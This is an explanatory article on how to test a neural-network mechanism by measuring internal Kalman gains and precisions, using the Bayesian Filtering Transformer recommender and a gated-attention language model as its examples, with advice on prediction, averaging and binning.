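# Testing a proposed mechanism in a trained neural network by measuring its internal gains and precisions

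## What gains and precisions are, and the claim used as the main example

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input into an output through layers of simple arithmetic. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, numbers that training adjusts over many examples until the outputs improve. Engineers who change a network's design and get better results usually explain them by a mechanism. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses that word for the arrangement of internal values and operations that together produce a behaviour. The explanation can be wrong even when the improvement is real. A new component may help because it works as its designers intended, but it may also help by adding parameters, steadying the training, or supplying information that the old network lacked.

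One way to test a proposed mechanism is to record quantities inside the trained network, such as gains and precisions, and see whether they vary as the mechanism requires. A gain is a number, usually between 0 and 1, that sets how much of a new signal the network adds to its current state. A precision is the inverse of a variance and measures confidence in an estimate, so an estimate that varies less has a higher precision. If a design is supposed to discount unreliable signals, its gain should be lower wherever the signals are unreliable, which anyone with access to the trained network can check.

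In May 2026, Long and colleagues published the Bayesian Filtering Transformer (BFT), which is mainly used to recommend products. This kind of check is unusually direct in the BFT because each layer computes explicit precisions and an explicit gain. The researchers recorded both after training and presented the values as confirmation of their mechanism.

### The parts of a transformer

BFT is a modified version of the transformer, the design behind most current language models. A transformer processes a sequence of tokens, which in a language model are words or pieces of words. In a recommender, the tokens are the items a user bought, watched or reviewed, in chronological order.

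The network holds a list of numbers, called the hidden state, for each position in the sequence. This list starts as a learned list for the item at that position, and each layer then changes it. The BFT recommender has two layers and uses 64 numbers per position.

An attention layer moves information between positions. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) describes the steps. The layer computes three new lists from each hidden state, called the query, the key and the value. It compares the query at one position with the keys at the others, and better matches get higher scores. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1. The layer's output for that position is the weighted average of the values. For example, if a user has reviewed a tent, a sleeping bag and a yoga mat, and the weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the output is mostly the tent's value.

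A feed-forward layer works on each position separately. It expands the hidden state into a longer list (256 numbers in BFT), applies a nonlinear function, and shrinks the result back to the original length.

Neither layer overwrites the hidden state. A residual connection adds the layer's output to what was already there, so that earlier information stays available further up. With h for the hidden state, and leaving out some rescaling steps as Barez and colleagues do, one full layer of an ordinary transformer is:

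h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + FeedForward(h′)

BFT changes the addition in the top line. An ordinary transformer adds the attention output at full strength, whatever its quality, which amounts to a gain fixed at 1. BFT first multiplies the attention output by a gain that it computes for each position.

### Precision and the Kalman gain

The formula for that gain comes from the Kalman filter, a method that Rudolf Kálmán invented in 1960 for estimating an unknown quantity from noisy measurements. Spacecraft navigation and robotics both use it. *An Elementary Introduction to Kalman Filtering* (Pei, Fussell and colleagues, 2017) introduces the method with an example of two sensors that measure a processor's temperature, one noisier than the other. Throwing away the noisier reading wastes information, and a plain average gives it too much influence. The weighted average with the smallest variance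 weights each reading by its precision.

In a running estimate, one of the two "readings" is the estimate so far and the other is the new measurement. The precision attached to the state before the new signal arrives is the prior precision, λ̂. The precision attached to the new signal is the observation precision, λobs. The Kalman gain K weighs one against the other:

K = λobs / (λ̂ + λobs)

new estimate = old estimate + K × (measurement − old estimate)

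new precision = λ̂ + λobs

Suppose an old estimate of 60 °C has a prior precision of 2, and a new measurement of 65 °C has an observation precision of 8. The gain is 8 / (2 + 8) = 0.8, so the estimate moves by 0.8 of the five-degree difference, to 64 °C. Its precision after the update, the posterior precision, is 2 + 8 = 10. The updated estimate has a variance of 0.1, lower than the old estimate's 0.5 and the measurement's 0.125.

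If another measurement of precision 8 now arrives, the prior precision is 10, so the gain is only 8/18, or about 0.44. The gain has fallen because the existing estimate has improved, even though the sensor is as good as before. It therefore helps to distinguish gain from precision. *Learning with Confidence* (2025) treats them as two entangled kinds of confidence, since precision describes the sensor, while the gain also depends on how uncertain the current estimate is. A prior precision of 20 and a measurement precision of 80 give the same gain of 0.8 as precisions of 2 and 8. A high gain can come from a reliable signal or a vague prior, and we can't tell which from the gain alone.

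For the weighting to be optimal, Pei and colleagues require that neither source be systematically off and that the two sources' errors be uncorrelated. The errors need not follow a bell curve. An engineer can measure the variance of a thermometer's errors by testing it against a better thermometer, but a number in a hidden state has no agreed true value to compare it with. BFT therefore calculates its precisions by formula from quantities already in the network, and whether they behave like degrees of confidence has to be measured.

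### One layer of BFT, step by step

Each position in BFT carries a hidden state h of 64 numbers and a precision λ̂ for each number. The designers initialise each item's starting precision from its frequency rank, with lower values for rare items, and training can then adjust it. The design therefore gives the network information about frequency before any layer runs.

The layer begins with attention, much as usual. It computes the ordinary attention weights, multiplies each by the average precision of the position it points to, and rescales the results to sum to 1. A position now counts for more if it is relevant and if its state has a high precision. Call the final weights w and the values v. The output is the weighted average

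e = Σ w × v

and this average plays the part of the new measurement.

Next the layer needs a precision for e. It estimates a variance and inverts it:

Var = (S + 1/d_k) / (n_eff + 1)

λobs = 1 / Var

S is the weighted squared residual, Σ w × (v − e)², which is large when the values are far from their average. The effective sample size, n_eff, is 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights. It measures how many positions attention effectively averages over. Four positions with equal weights give n_eff = 4, while weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give about 1.9 because one position dominates. d_k is the length of a value list inside one attention head. BFT's recommender splits its 64 numbers between two heads, so d_k is 32.

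The formula relies on the rule that an average of many independent readings varies less than a single reading. It estimates the scatter from the values and uses n_eff as the number of readings. Without the extra terms, the estimate would be S / (n_eff − 1), which becomes 0/0 when attention rests on one position, because n_eff is then 1 and S is 0. To avoid this, Long and colleagues in effect add one imaginary reading with a squared deviation of 1/d_k.

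For example, with four equally weighted positions and S = 0.05, the variance is (0.05 + 0.03125) / 5 = 0.01625, so the observation precision is about 62. With all the weight on one position, the variance is (0 + 0.03125) / 2, so the precision is exactly 64. The constant that the designers chose determines this second value, regardless of the sequence's content. The value occurs at the start of every sequence in a recommender that allows attention only to the current and earlier items.

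Now the layer updates the state and its precision:

K = λobs / (λ̂ + λobs)

h′ = h + K × e

λ′ = λ̂ + λobs

The gain and the posterior precision λ′ are the textbook ones, calculated separately for each of the 64 numbers. The middle line differs from the textbook Kalman filter, which moves its estimate by K times the *difference* between the measurement and the old estimate, so that a gain of 1 replaces the old estimate. BFT instead moves the state by K times the attention average itself. A gain of 1 gives the ordinary residual connection and a gain of 0 leaves attention out, but the old state remains in full whatever the gain. The two updates agree only if e already represents the difference between the new evidence and the old state, and the formula doesn't guarantee that it will after training.

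The feed-forward layer comes last. It changes the state in the ordinary way, h″ = h′ + FeedForward(h′), and the precision has to change with it:

λ″ = 1 / ((1 + J)² / λ′ + Q)

J measures how strongly the feed-forward output at one of the 64 places responds to a small change in the input at the same place. With the residual connection included, the layer multiplies a small error by 1 + J, and so multiplies the variance by (1 + J)². Each layer also learns to add an amount of variance Q, the process noise. In a Kalman filter, Q accounts for drift in the world between measurements and keeps precision from growing without limit.

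The posterior precision in the temperature example is 10. It stays at 10 if J = 0 and Q = 0, and falls to about 3.6 if J = 0.5 and Q = 0.05. With J = −0.5 and the same Q, it rises to about 13.3 because the layer then shrinks errors. The result λ″ becomes the prior precision λ̂ of the next layer, where the cycle repeats. A prior precision recorded at the second layer therefore reflects the item's starting value, one round of attention and one pass through a feed-forward layer.

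### What the recommender does, and how much it improved

Long and colleagues built these layers into three existing recommenders and tried each on six data sets. In 16 of the 18 combinations, the rate of correct recommendations rose by more than chance would easily explain. The analysis of internal values concerns one combination, SASRec (a transformer recommender from 2018) on Amazon reviews of sports and outdoor goods.

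The Sports data contain 296,337 reviews of 18,357 items by 35,598 users, according to *Bradley-Terry Rankings for Recommender Systems Across Dataset Taxonomies* (2026). Long and colleagues give 25,598 users in their summary, but this is evidently a mistake, since their own breakdown by user activity adds up to 35,598. The reviews date from May 1996 to July 2014 and come only from users who wrote at least five (*Unified Semantic and ID Representation Learning for Deep Recommenders*, 2025). Users wrote about eight reviews each on average.

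The task is to predict each user's next item. The researchers held back each user's last item, trained the network on the earlier ones, and had it rank the entire catalogue. A hit means the missing item appeared in the top ten. They trained SASRec with and without BFT from 20 random seeds, the numbers that fix a network's initial parameters and the order of its training data, and compared the two versions seed by seed. Across all users, the hit rate rose from 4.96% to 5.22%, a relative increase of about 5%.

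That average hides a large difference between rare and popular items. Long and colleagues sorted the items into five groups by how often they occur, on Sports and on MovieLens-1M, a much denser set of film ratings:

| Item group | Change in top-ten hits, Sports | Change in top-ten hits, MovieLens-1M |
|---|---|---|
| Rarest fifth | +14.5% | +13.3% |
| Second | +2.0% | +5.3% |
| Third | +1.4% | +6.0% |
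| Fourth | +4.5% | +0.4% |
| Most popular fifth | +0.4% | +3.7% |

On Sports, the rarest fifth gained 14.5% and the most popular fifth 0.4%. Only the change for the rarest group was statistically significant. The gains do not rise steadily with rarity across the groups in between, so the Sports result is better read as a jump at the rare end. On MovieLens-1M the popular films gained too. Long and colleagues say this is because BFT also helps users with short histories, whose held-back items in that data set tend to be popular films.

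It is unclear what "fifth" means. The published description gives each Sports group 3,672 items, with mean frequencies of 13, 60, 103, 153 and 350. If frequency means the number of times an item occurs in the data, those groups would need about 2.5 million reviews, more than eight times as many as exist. The actual average is 16.14 reviews per item. The rarest group also supplies 76% of the test cases, which is odd if it holds only the least-reviewed fifth of the catalogue. Both figures would make sense if the lowest group held most of the catalogue. The comparison is still valid as one between items with at most 43 occurrences and items with 198 or more, but "rare" may include typical products as well as obscure ones.

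### Why better results for rare items do not identify the cause

The designers expected this pattern. The network has few examples of a rare item to learn from, so a method that tracks uncertainty should help most with rare items. Long and colleagues nevertheless acknowledge that the pattern "does not by itself prove" that the gain produced the improvement.

They are right to, because the step from SASRec to BFT changes several things at once. The gain scales the output of attention, but precision also alters the attention weights before the gain is applied. Each item also gets its own parameter, initialised from its frequency rank, which ordinary SASRec does not have. Any of these changes could favour rare items. BFT might also work as a regulariser, which keeps a network from fitting chance patterns in its training data. Regularisers tend to help most where data are scarce, however they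 work, and Long and colleagues themselves describe precision tracking partly in these terms.

Arithmetic also contributes, because the percentages in the table are relative to each group's own starting point, and recommenders usually do worse on rare items. One extra hit per thousand test cases raises a hit rate of 1% by a tenth, but a hit rate of 10% by only a hundredth. The same absolute improvement in every group could therefore appear as a larger percentage improvement for rare items.

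A network could produce the same table of results even if its gain played no part in the improvement. But there would then be no particular reason for the gain to vary with item frequency as the designers' account requires. This is why the designers moved from examining the recommendations to examining the values inside the model.

### The published internal measurement

Long and colleagues recorded the Kalman gain and the prior precision at Layer 2 of the trained Sports model for all 18,357 items. The gain was about 0.77 for rare items and 0.85 for popular ones. Its Spearman correlation with item frequency, which compares two rankings on a scale from −1 to 1, was ρ = 0.126. The p-value, which is the probability of a correlation at least this far from zero if the two rankings were unrelated, was below 10^-65. The prior precision was about 16 for rare items and 10 for popular ones, with ρ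 = −0.082 and a p-value below 10^-27. Long and colleagues present these results as confirmation that the improvement for rare items comes from a mechanism that operates while the model runs, and not merely from the numbers each item starts with.

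## Deriving predictions that could fail

The lower gain for rare items is stronger evidence for the mechanism if the mechanism ruled out other results. If the designers could have explained a higher gain just as easily, the measurement had little chance of proving them wrong. The philosopher Deborah Mayo calls a test severe when it would probably have exposed a flaw in a claim, had there been one. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) applies this standard to predictive software, and the standard suits internal measurements equally well.

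### The mechanism as a chain of links

Long, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Precision Tracked Transformer via Kalman Filtering, Kriging and Process Noise*, describe the mechanism for rare items in one sentence. A rare item starts with a low precision and its context is noisy, so the network updates its state mainly through the feed-forward layer and not through attention. That sentence contains several claims, and one can be false while the others hold. It helps to write them out as a chain, with a quantity, a place and a direction for each:

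| Link | Quantity to record | Where | Expected for rare items |
|---|---|---|---|
| The item starts with little confidence | Starting precision | Before Layer 1 | Lower |
| Its context is noisy | Scatter of the attended values, S | Each attention layer | Higher |
| Noise lowers confidence in the attention output | λobs | Each attention layer | Lower |
| The network therefore adds less of that output | K | Each attention layer | Lower |
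| The feed-forward layer does more of the work | Its share of the change in the state | Each layer | Larger |
| Recommendations improve as a result | Hit rate when someone alters the gain | Output | Falls if the gain rises |

The chain still lacks sizes, but the formulas supply some. Rearranging the Kalman gain gives

K / (1 − K) = λobs / λ̂

so only the ratio of the two precisions matters. Suppose rare items have twice the scatter of popular ones, with the same prior precision and the same effective sample size. Their observation precision is then about half as high (as long as S is well above the constant 1/32 in the formula). If popular items have a gain of 0.85, rare items should have one of about 0.74. A researcher who measured twice the scatter and then found a gain of 0.84 would know that one of these assumptions was wrong.

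The prediction also depends on the layer. At Layer 1, the prior precision is the starting precision. Before training, this is about 0.69 for the rarest items and higher for popular ones, by an amount that grows with their frequency rank. If that amount is 1 for the most popular item, and both it and a rare item have an observation precision of 10, the gains are 0.86 for the popular item and 0.94 for the rare one. The low starting precision therefore raises a rare item's gain, while the noisy context lowers it. By Layer 2, a feed-forward layer has changed the precisions, so the starting values no longer determine which item's is larger.

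A prediction is also a stronger test if the researcher writes it down before the analysis. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), a study of the internals of small transformers, sets numerical thresholds in advance so that a claim that misses its threshold "cannot be silently re-scoped to a weaker form". For the BFT, a threshold might have been a Layer 2 gain at least 0.05 lower for the rarest items than for the most popular. The recorded difference of about 0.08 would have met that threshold and been stronger evidence than it is now.

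### Frequency alone fixes no direction

The Kalman formula does not imply that rare items have a lower gain, or a higher one, just because the network knows less about them. In the table below, both of the popular item's precisions are twice the rare item's, and the two gains are equal. A small change to either precision would make one gain larger than the other.

| Item | λ̂ | λobs | K |
|---|---|---|---|
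| Rare | 1 | 4 | 0.80 |
| Popular | 2 | 8 | 0.80 |
| Popular, with a noisier context | 2 | 6 | 0.75 |
| Popular, with a less certain prior | 1.5 | 8 | 0.84 |

The gain rises with frequency only if the observation precision grows by a larger factor than the prior precision. To predict whether the gain will rise or fall, the designers need a reason to expect one precision to grow more than the other.

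The usual Kalman account of learning predicts the opposite of the BFT result. *Estimation-uncertainty affects decisions with and without learning opportunities* uses a Kalman filter to model how people learn what different options are worth. Each time a person samples an option, the estimate of its value becomes more certain and the learning rate falls. If the first estimate is as uncertain as a single outcome, the learning rate goes 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. Familiar options should therefore have the lower gain, but in the BFT the popular items had the higher gain.

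"Noisier" is just as ambiguous as "rarer". *A model for learning based on the joint estimation of stochasticity* separates two kinds of noise in a Kalman filter: volatility, which is how fast the true value drifts, and stochasticity, which is how far each outcome falls from the true value. Both make the data look more erratic, but volatility makes the old estimate less reliable and raises the learning rate, or gain, while stochasticity makes the new outcome less reliable and lowers it. We therefore can't predict the gain from a claim that rare items are noisy unless the claim specifies whether the noise is volatility or stochasticity.

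### A difference, or a difference in one direction

In the appendix on their internal measurement, Long and colleagues write that the gain and the prior precision should "differ systematically" with item frequency. This prediction doesn't specify a direction, so a higher gain for rare items would have satisfied it as well as a lower one. Only a gain unrelated to frequency would have counted against it, which is unlikely in a network that receives each item's frequency rank at the start.

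The paper's main text makes a more definite claim, that rare items should have a lower gain if their updates go through the feed-forward layer and not through attention. They did have a lower gain, which deserves some credit. But the claim appears in the same paper as the result, with no sign of which came first, and its other premise, the low starting precision, implies a higher gain.

The prior precision is a harder case. Long and colleagues say that a "naïve reading" would predict a lower value for rare items, but the recorded value was higher. They explain the reversal by what happens between the starting value and Layer 2. They may be right, but the recorded value cannot test their explanation because they already had it when they proposed the explanation.

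Long and colleagues predict the same pattern in their other two recommenders, BERT4Rec and HSTU, with a lower gain and a higher Layer 2 prior precision for rare items. They had not recorded these values in either model, so a new measurement could contradict them. This is the best prediction in the appendix because it is still untested and specifies a layer and the direction of both differences.

### Relations that hold by definition

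Some relations between internal quantities cannot fail. In any BFT, trained or not, a plot of K against λobs / λ̂ falls exactly on one curve, because the program calculates K from those two numbers. The posterior precision always exceeds the prior precision, because the program calculates it by adding a positive number to the prior precision. In the Sports model, λobs is always 64 at the first position of a sequence. Checking these facts can reveal a bug in the code, but they hold however the network learned to recommend products.

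A simple check is whether the relation would still hold if random numbers replaced the trained parameters. If it must hold even then, observing it gives no evidence about what training produced. Many cases are less clear, because two quantities can depend on a common term without one determining the other. The same paper contains examples of both kinds of case.

### The test on a gated language model

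Long and colleagues also applied their theory to a language model that they had not built. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, improved transformers by multiplying each attention output by a learned gate, a number between 0 and 1:

gate = σ(X × W), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

X is the current token's hidden state and W is a set of learned parameters. The Kalman gain can also be written as a sigmoid, K = σ(log(λobs / λ̂)). In BFT, a formula determines the sigmoid's input, whereas in the gated model the input depends on parameters learned in training.

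The gate also reduced the attention sink, the tendency of many transformers to give much of their attention to the first token regardless of what it is. In a 15-billion-parameter model, Qiu and colleagues found that the first token received 46.7% of attention without a gate and 7.3% with one gate per attention head. In Long and colleagues' Kalman explanation, a layer whose gain is fixed at 1 has to add its whole attention output to the state. It can preserve an already good state only by attending to a token whose value list is close to zero, and the first token comes to serve this purpose. A layer with a small gain can preserve the state without a sink.

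To test this, they ran a released gated model with 1 billion parameters on Wikipedia text, in sequences of about 1,000 to 10,000 tokens. The model has 28 layers with 16 heads each, 448 in total. They recorded the attention weights, values and gates, then computed an observation precision and a gain from the weights and values, setting the prior precision to 1. The gain the model actually applies is its learned gate, and it neither contains nor uses the computed gain.

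#### The 0.28% match

The "predicted" and "measured" gains both come from BFT's formula. The researchers computed the measured gain by applying the formula to the model's attention weights and values. To get the predicted gain, they fitted the one free constant, λ, to the result at the shortest text length, then put the recorded effective sample size and scatter into the same formula. The predicted gain stayed within 0.28% of the measured gain at all five longer lengths, but it would have done so even if the model had learned nothing resembling a Kalman filter. The match does show that the formula gives nearly the same answer from summary values as from individual positions, which is a useful check on the arithmetic.

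#### The correlation with first-token attention

Across the 448 heads, the computed gain correlated at 0.25 with the share of attention on the first token. Long and colleagues take this to confirm that heads with a gain near 1 need a sink.

Both quantities depend on the attention weights, so some correlation between them could appear without the proposed cause. If a head puts all its weight on the first token, the constant in the formula sets the observation precision, as it does at the first position in the Sports model. With value lists of 128 numbers, λobs is then 256 and K is 256/257, or 0.996, whatever the model has learned. No head in the study came close to this extreme (none gave the first token more than 30% of its weight on average), so a correlation of 0.25 does not follow from the definition alone.

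A more serious problem is that Long and colleagues plot the computed gain, but the sink argument concerns the gain a layer *applies*, which here is the gate. The argument predicts that heads with gates near 1 have more first-token attention. The size of the computed gain is also partly arbitrary. Doubling every value in a head and halving the parameters that read the head's output would leave the model's behavior unchanged, but it would quadruple the scatter and reduce a computed gain of 0.75 to about 0.43.

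The correlation tests whether two summaries of attention vary together across heads. They vary together weakly, and much of the pattern follows layer depth. Every head that gave the first token more than 5% of its attention was in Layers 6 to 18.

#### The gate that barely moved

The third result compares a computed quantity with one that the model learned, so the prediction could have failed. Between the shortest and longest texts, the effective sample size rose from 32.5 to 70.7, the observation precision rose by 28%, and the gate rose from 0.277 to 0.304. Long and colleagues call the gate "statistically indistinguishable" from a constant because the change is smaller than the spread of ±0.075 at each length. But that spread includes differences between layers, samples and positions, so it does not measure the uncertainty in the average.

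If the gate were a Kalman gain with a fixed prior precision, a 28% rise in λobs would have raised it from 0.277 to about 0.33. It rose only about half as far on the log-odds scale, which is the scale of the input to σ. The averages cover only the last seven layers, which the researchers chose because λobs varies with length there. The rise in λobs is therefore partly a result of that choice, though the gate's behaviour is not.

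It is hard to say which theory a nearly flat gate supports. Long and colleagues predicted it, reasoning that the gate receives only the current token and so cannot detect how much context precedes it. But in a deep layer that token's hidden state already contains the output of earlier attention layers, so information about the context could reach the gate. They also say that the Kalman framework explains why gates help. A gate that closely followed λobs would have been good evidence for that, but this gate varies little with λobs, which suggests that it helps for some other reason. They did not test the prediction that would bear on this most directly, that replacing the gate with the computed gain improves results on long texts.

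Qiu and colleagues have their own explanation, which is that the gate adds a nonlinear step and shuts out irrelevant context by staying close to 0 most of the time. They tested the second part by training a model whose gate could only take values between 0.5 and 1. If near-zero gates remove the sink, this restriction should bring it back. It did, with the first token receiving 45.1% of attention, against 4.8% with an unrestricted gate of the same kind. The result also fits the Kalman explanation, because a gate of at least 0.5 cannot leave the state unchanged. But Long and colleagues go too far when they write that the pressure to form a sink vanishes once the gain is below 1, since the restricted gate averaged 0.653 and the sink was almost as large as with no gate.

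### Tasks with a known right answer

A prediction that gives only the direction of an effect is right half the time by chance, and one that also gives the size is much harder to get right that way. Nobody knows what the right gain or precision would be for product reviews or ordinary text, but researchers can invent a task whose best possible answer they can calculate.

Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, tested small transformers on a prediction task. A hidden rule pairs each of 20 inputs with a different one of 20 outputs. The network receives the pairs one by one and predicts the next output. After 10 pairs, the 10 remaining outputs are equally likely, so the correct uncertainty is log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. After 18 pairs, it is exactly 1 bit. The transformer's uncertainty differed from the correct value by an average of 0.003 bits. A network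 of similar size without attention was off by 1.85 bits, so it was possible to fail the test. Since two different predictions can have the same uncertainty, Agarwal and colleagues also compared the full probabilities, which agreed closely.

Theory can also predict the size of a network's errors. In *Learning Source Structure*, Feder and Urbanke (2026) trained transformers on random sequences in which each symbol stood for a pair of independent parts. They then scrambled the symbols so that the parts were no longer independent. An ideal predictor that still assumed independence would keep losing 2.237 bits per symbol, however long the sequence, and the transformer lost 2.309.

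Another of their predictions shows why it is useful to check which other predictors would produce the same result. Changing the rule for one part mid-sequence should increase the prediction loss by about 0.173 bits, and changing the rules for both should increase it by twice that, 0.345. The measured increase for both was 0.350. Feder and Urbanke point out that any predictor that handles the two parts separately and in the same way would show the doubling, whether or not it reasons by probability. They add that a matching error rate does not establish how the network computes its answer.

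To test a proposed mechanism, a prediction has to concern something inside the network. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on symbols from a simple random process with three hidden states. A number x sets how readily the process changes state. Their theory predicts that the attention paid to a symbol n places back is proportional to (1 − 3x)^n. With x = 0.15, each step back should multiply the attention by 0.55, and the trained network matched this closely.

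The researchers had noticed the decay before they derived it, so its match with the theory is weaker evidence than it looks. The theory also has a less obvious consequence when x is above 1/3. The factor 1 − 3x is then negative, so the required pattern alternates in sign. Attention weights cannot be negative, so a single head should fail and two heads, one for each sign, should succeed, which is what happened.

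A Kalman mechanism would suit this treatment well. *Two-Layer Linear Auto-Regressive Models Estimate Latent States* (2026) proves that when a simple linear network is trained only to predict the next output of a linear system, its hidden layer comes to approximate the Kalman filter's estimate. The difference between the two shrinks roughly as 1/√T, where T is the amount of training data. The best gain is easy to calculate for a quantity that drifts at random while a noisy sensor measures it. With a drift variance of 0.5 per step and a sensor variance of 1, the gain settles at 1/2. Raising the sensor variance to 3 lowers the gain to 1/3, while raising only the drift variance to 4/3 increases it to 2/3.

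A BFT trained on such data could be tested against definite predicted gains, but its designers would first have to specify what each layer is estimating. The textbook filter updates once per measurement, while BFT updates once per layer and by a different rule, so without that specification no one can calculate the gain a layer should have.

### What rival accounts predict

Several explanations may fit the same result. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of a translation model that may choose grammatical gender either by using a person's profession as a proxy or by representing gender directly. Both explanations hold up when researchers repeat the analysis, so researchers can distinguish between them only by testing their different predictions for unfamiliar inputs.

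The table below does the same for the BFT measurement. A plus sign means the quantity rises from rare items to popular ones at Layer 2, a minus sign means it falls, and a zero means it stays the same. Two accounts match both recorded signs. One is the account in the appendix. In the other, the feed-forward layer amplifies popular items' states more, which lowers their precision. The two predict different signs for λobs, which Long and colleagues did not report. The account in the second-to-last row fits any combination of signs, so separating it from the others requires a different kind of evidence.

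| Account | K | λ̂ | λobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular items have a more certain prior, and contexts are equally noisy | − | + | 0 |
| Rare items have noisier contexts, and priors are equal | + | 0 | + |
| Both precisions grow with frequency by the same factor | 0 | + | + |
| The feed-forward layer amplifies popular items' states more | + | − | 0 |
| Rare items have noisier contexts, and processing reverses the order of the priors (the appendix's account) | + | − | + |
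| BFT helps only as a regulariser, and the gain plays no part | any | any | any |
| Recorded values | + | − | not reported |

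## Recording the values and grouping inputs by frequency

Long and colleagues published two of the three terms in the gain formula, K and λ̂. For a single occurrence of an item, these determine the third:

λobs = λ̂ × K / (1 − K)

But the published figures are averages over many occurrences, and this calculation can give badly wrong results when applied to averages. Anyone repeating the measurement should store all three terms for every occurrence and average them afterwards.

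### The recording procedure

The researcher first freezes the network, so that running it no longer changes its parameters. To save time after training, BFT by default uses a running average of J, the term for how strongly the feed-forward layer responds to small changes, instead of computing J for each input. If one average serves every item, the recorded λ̂ cannot show whether the feed-forward layer amplifies popular items' states more than rare items' states, as one of the rival accounts proposed. λ̂ is therefore worth recording twice, once with the average and once with J computed for each input.

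The next step is to switch off dropout, a training technique that sets randomly chosen numbers to zero (half of them in BFT's recommender) and scales up the rest. Dropout can change the measured precision even when the data stay the same. Suppose attention averages equally over two positions and both values are 0.2. The scatter S is 0, and the formula gives an observation precision of 96. If dropout changes one value to 0 and the other to 0.4, S rises to 0.04 and the precision falls to about 42.

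The researcher then runs the network on inputs held out from training. In the usual test for recommenders, only the last item of each history is new, so most of the input is training data. To get entirely new histories, the researcher has to set aside some users before training. A tenth of the Sports users would supply about 30,000 reviews of 18,357 items, an average of fewer than two per item. As a compromise, the researcher can record values for both kinds of history and check that they agree.

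For each occurrence, the researcher should store K, λ̂ and λobs at every layer, along with the item, its position, the sequence length, the scatter and the effective sample size. Position matters because λobs is always 64 at the start of a sequence, and about one Sports review in eight is a user's first. The network is small, so storing K, λ̂ and λobs for the whole data set takes less than half a gigabyte. Each is a list of 64 numbers at each of two layers, which makes 384 numbers per occurrence.

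Programmers usually collect such values with a forward hook, a piece of code that copies a layer's output while the network runs. *Attention, Dynamic Wave and Hybrid Sequence Mixers in Language Models* (2026) used hooks to record how strongly one layer forgot its earlier state at each token of a short sentence. The average forgetting rate ranged from 0.53 to 1.49 before the full stop and reached 2.19 at the full stop. But the full stop was also the last token, so one sentence is not enough to tell whether the punctuation or the position raised the rate.

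The researcher also has to choose which item to assign each value to, because the hidden state at a position starts from the item there but SASRec uses it to predict the *next* item. The earlier table groups hit rates by the item to be predicted, whereas a gain recorded at an item's own position describes that item as an input. A low gain after a rare purchase therefore doesn't imply a low gain when the correct recommendation is rare. Long and colleagues do not say which item they used. Storing both items with each value lets a researcher try both groupings.

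### From 64 gains to one number per item

Each occurrence has 64 gains per layer, 32 from each attention head. To get one gain per item, the researcher averages over these 64 numbers and then over the item's occurrences. The average doesn't show how a difference is spread across the gains. The difference of 0.08 between rare and popular items could arise if all 64 gains were 0.08 lower for rare items, or if five of them were 0 for rare items and 1 for popular ones and the rest were the same.

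Wang (2026), in *Abstention and Noise Filtering*, measured such differences in networks that multiply each value by a gate between 0 and 1 before attention averages the values. An average gate of 0.5 could mean that the gate halves every value, or that it passes half of them and blocks the rest. Wang therefore calculated how much the gates varied among the positions each query attended to, giving more weight to positions with more attention. A gate that is the same at every position scores zero. The variation was much larger in models with 50 million parameters than in those with 10 million, and it appeared at the size where blocking individual values began to improve predictions.

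Ratios such as K need further care, because the average of a ratio generally differs from the ratio of the averages. Here are two invented occurrences of one item:

| | λ̂ | λobs | K |
|---|---|---|---|
| First occurrence | 2 | 8 | 0.80 |
| Second occurrence | 30 | 10 | 0.25 |
| Average | 16 | 9 | 0.525 |

Putting the average precisions into the gain formula gives 9/25, or 0.36, rather than the average gain of 0.525. Calculating the observation precision from the average gain and average prior precision gives 17.7, almost twice the true average of 9.

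Averaging logarithms avoids this, because the logarithm turns the ratio into a subtraction:

log(K / (1 − K)) = log λobs − log λ̂

The relation holds for every occurrence, so it also holds for the averages. In the example, averaging the logarithms and converting back gives a prior precision of about 7.7, an observation precision of 8.9 and a gain of 0.54, which are consistent with the relation. However, this method magnifies differences in gain near 0 and 1. A rise from 0.99 to 0.999 counts as much as one from 0.5 to 0.91, though it hardly changes what the layer does, so it is sensible to report the ordinary average gain as well.

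### Caps and floors

Many networks limit their internal values to keep the arithmetic stable. BFT's recommender caps precision at 100. Suppose two items both have a prior precision of 10, and their observation precisions would be 120 and 400 without the cap. Their gains would then be 0.92 and 0.98, but with the cap both are 0.91. The recorded values would be the same for both items, even though their contexts differ greatly in reliability.

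λobs easily reaches such high values. With a scatter of 0.02, it passes 100 once attention averages over slightly more than four positions. Long and colleagues report that on Amazon's beauty products, where the values scatter little, λobs saturates under the default cap. They don't say how often this happens on Sports. In their language-model experiments, they set the cap to 3. If both precisions reached it, the gain would be 0.5 for every token.

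The process noise Q acts as a softer cap. The formula for the precision after the feed-forward layer gives at most 1/Q, so a learned Q of 0.05 keeps it below 20. If J is 0, posterior precisions of 50 and 100 become 14.3 and 16.7, so the second is only 17% larger than the first instead of twice as large.

Floors have the same effect at the low end, where they give all very low values the same number. The remedy for hard limits is to store the values before the cap or floor is applied, and to report the share of values that reach each limit in each frequency group. If popular items reach the cap more often, the difference in precision recorded after capping will be too small.

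### Choosing the bins

Item frequencies usually have a long tail, with a few very popular items and a great many rare ones. Imagine a catalogue of 1,000 items in which the most popular occurs 1,000 times, the second 500 times, the third 333 times and so on. Three ways of dividing it into five bins give very different groups:

| Type of bin | Items in each bin, rarest first | Frequencies in the top bin |
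|---|---|---|
| Equal width | 996, 2, 1, 0, 1 | 801 to 1,000 |
| Equal count | 200, 200, 200, 200, 200 | 5 to 1,000 |
| Logarithmic | 749, 188, 48, 12, 3 | 252 to 1,000 |

Equal-width bins are nearly useless because one bin holds almost everything. Equal-count bins hold similar numbers of items, but four of the five cover items that occur one to five times, and the top bin mixes items that occur five times with one that occurs 1,000 times. They can also put items that occur equally often in different bins. In Long and colleagues' Sports groups, for example, the lowest range ends at 43 and the next starts at 43.

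In logarithmic binning, the upper limit of each bin is the same multiple of its lower limit, about four in this example. These bins work best when the frequency distribution has a long tail, provided the researcher shows how many items each bin holds, since the average for the top bin may be based on only three items.

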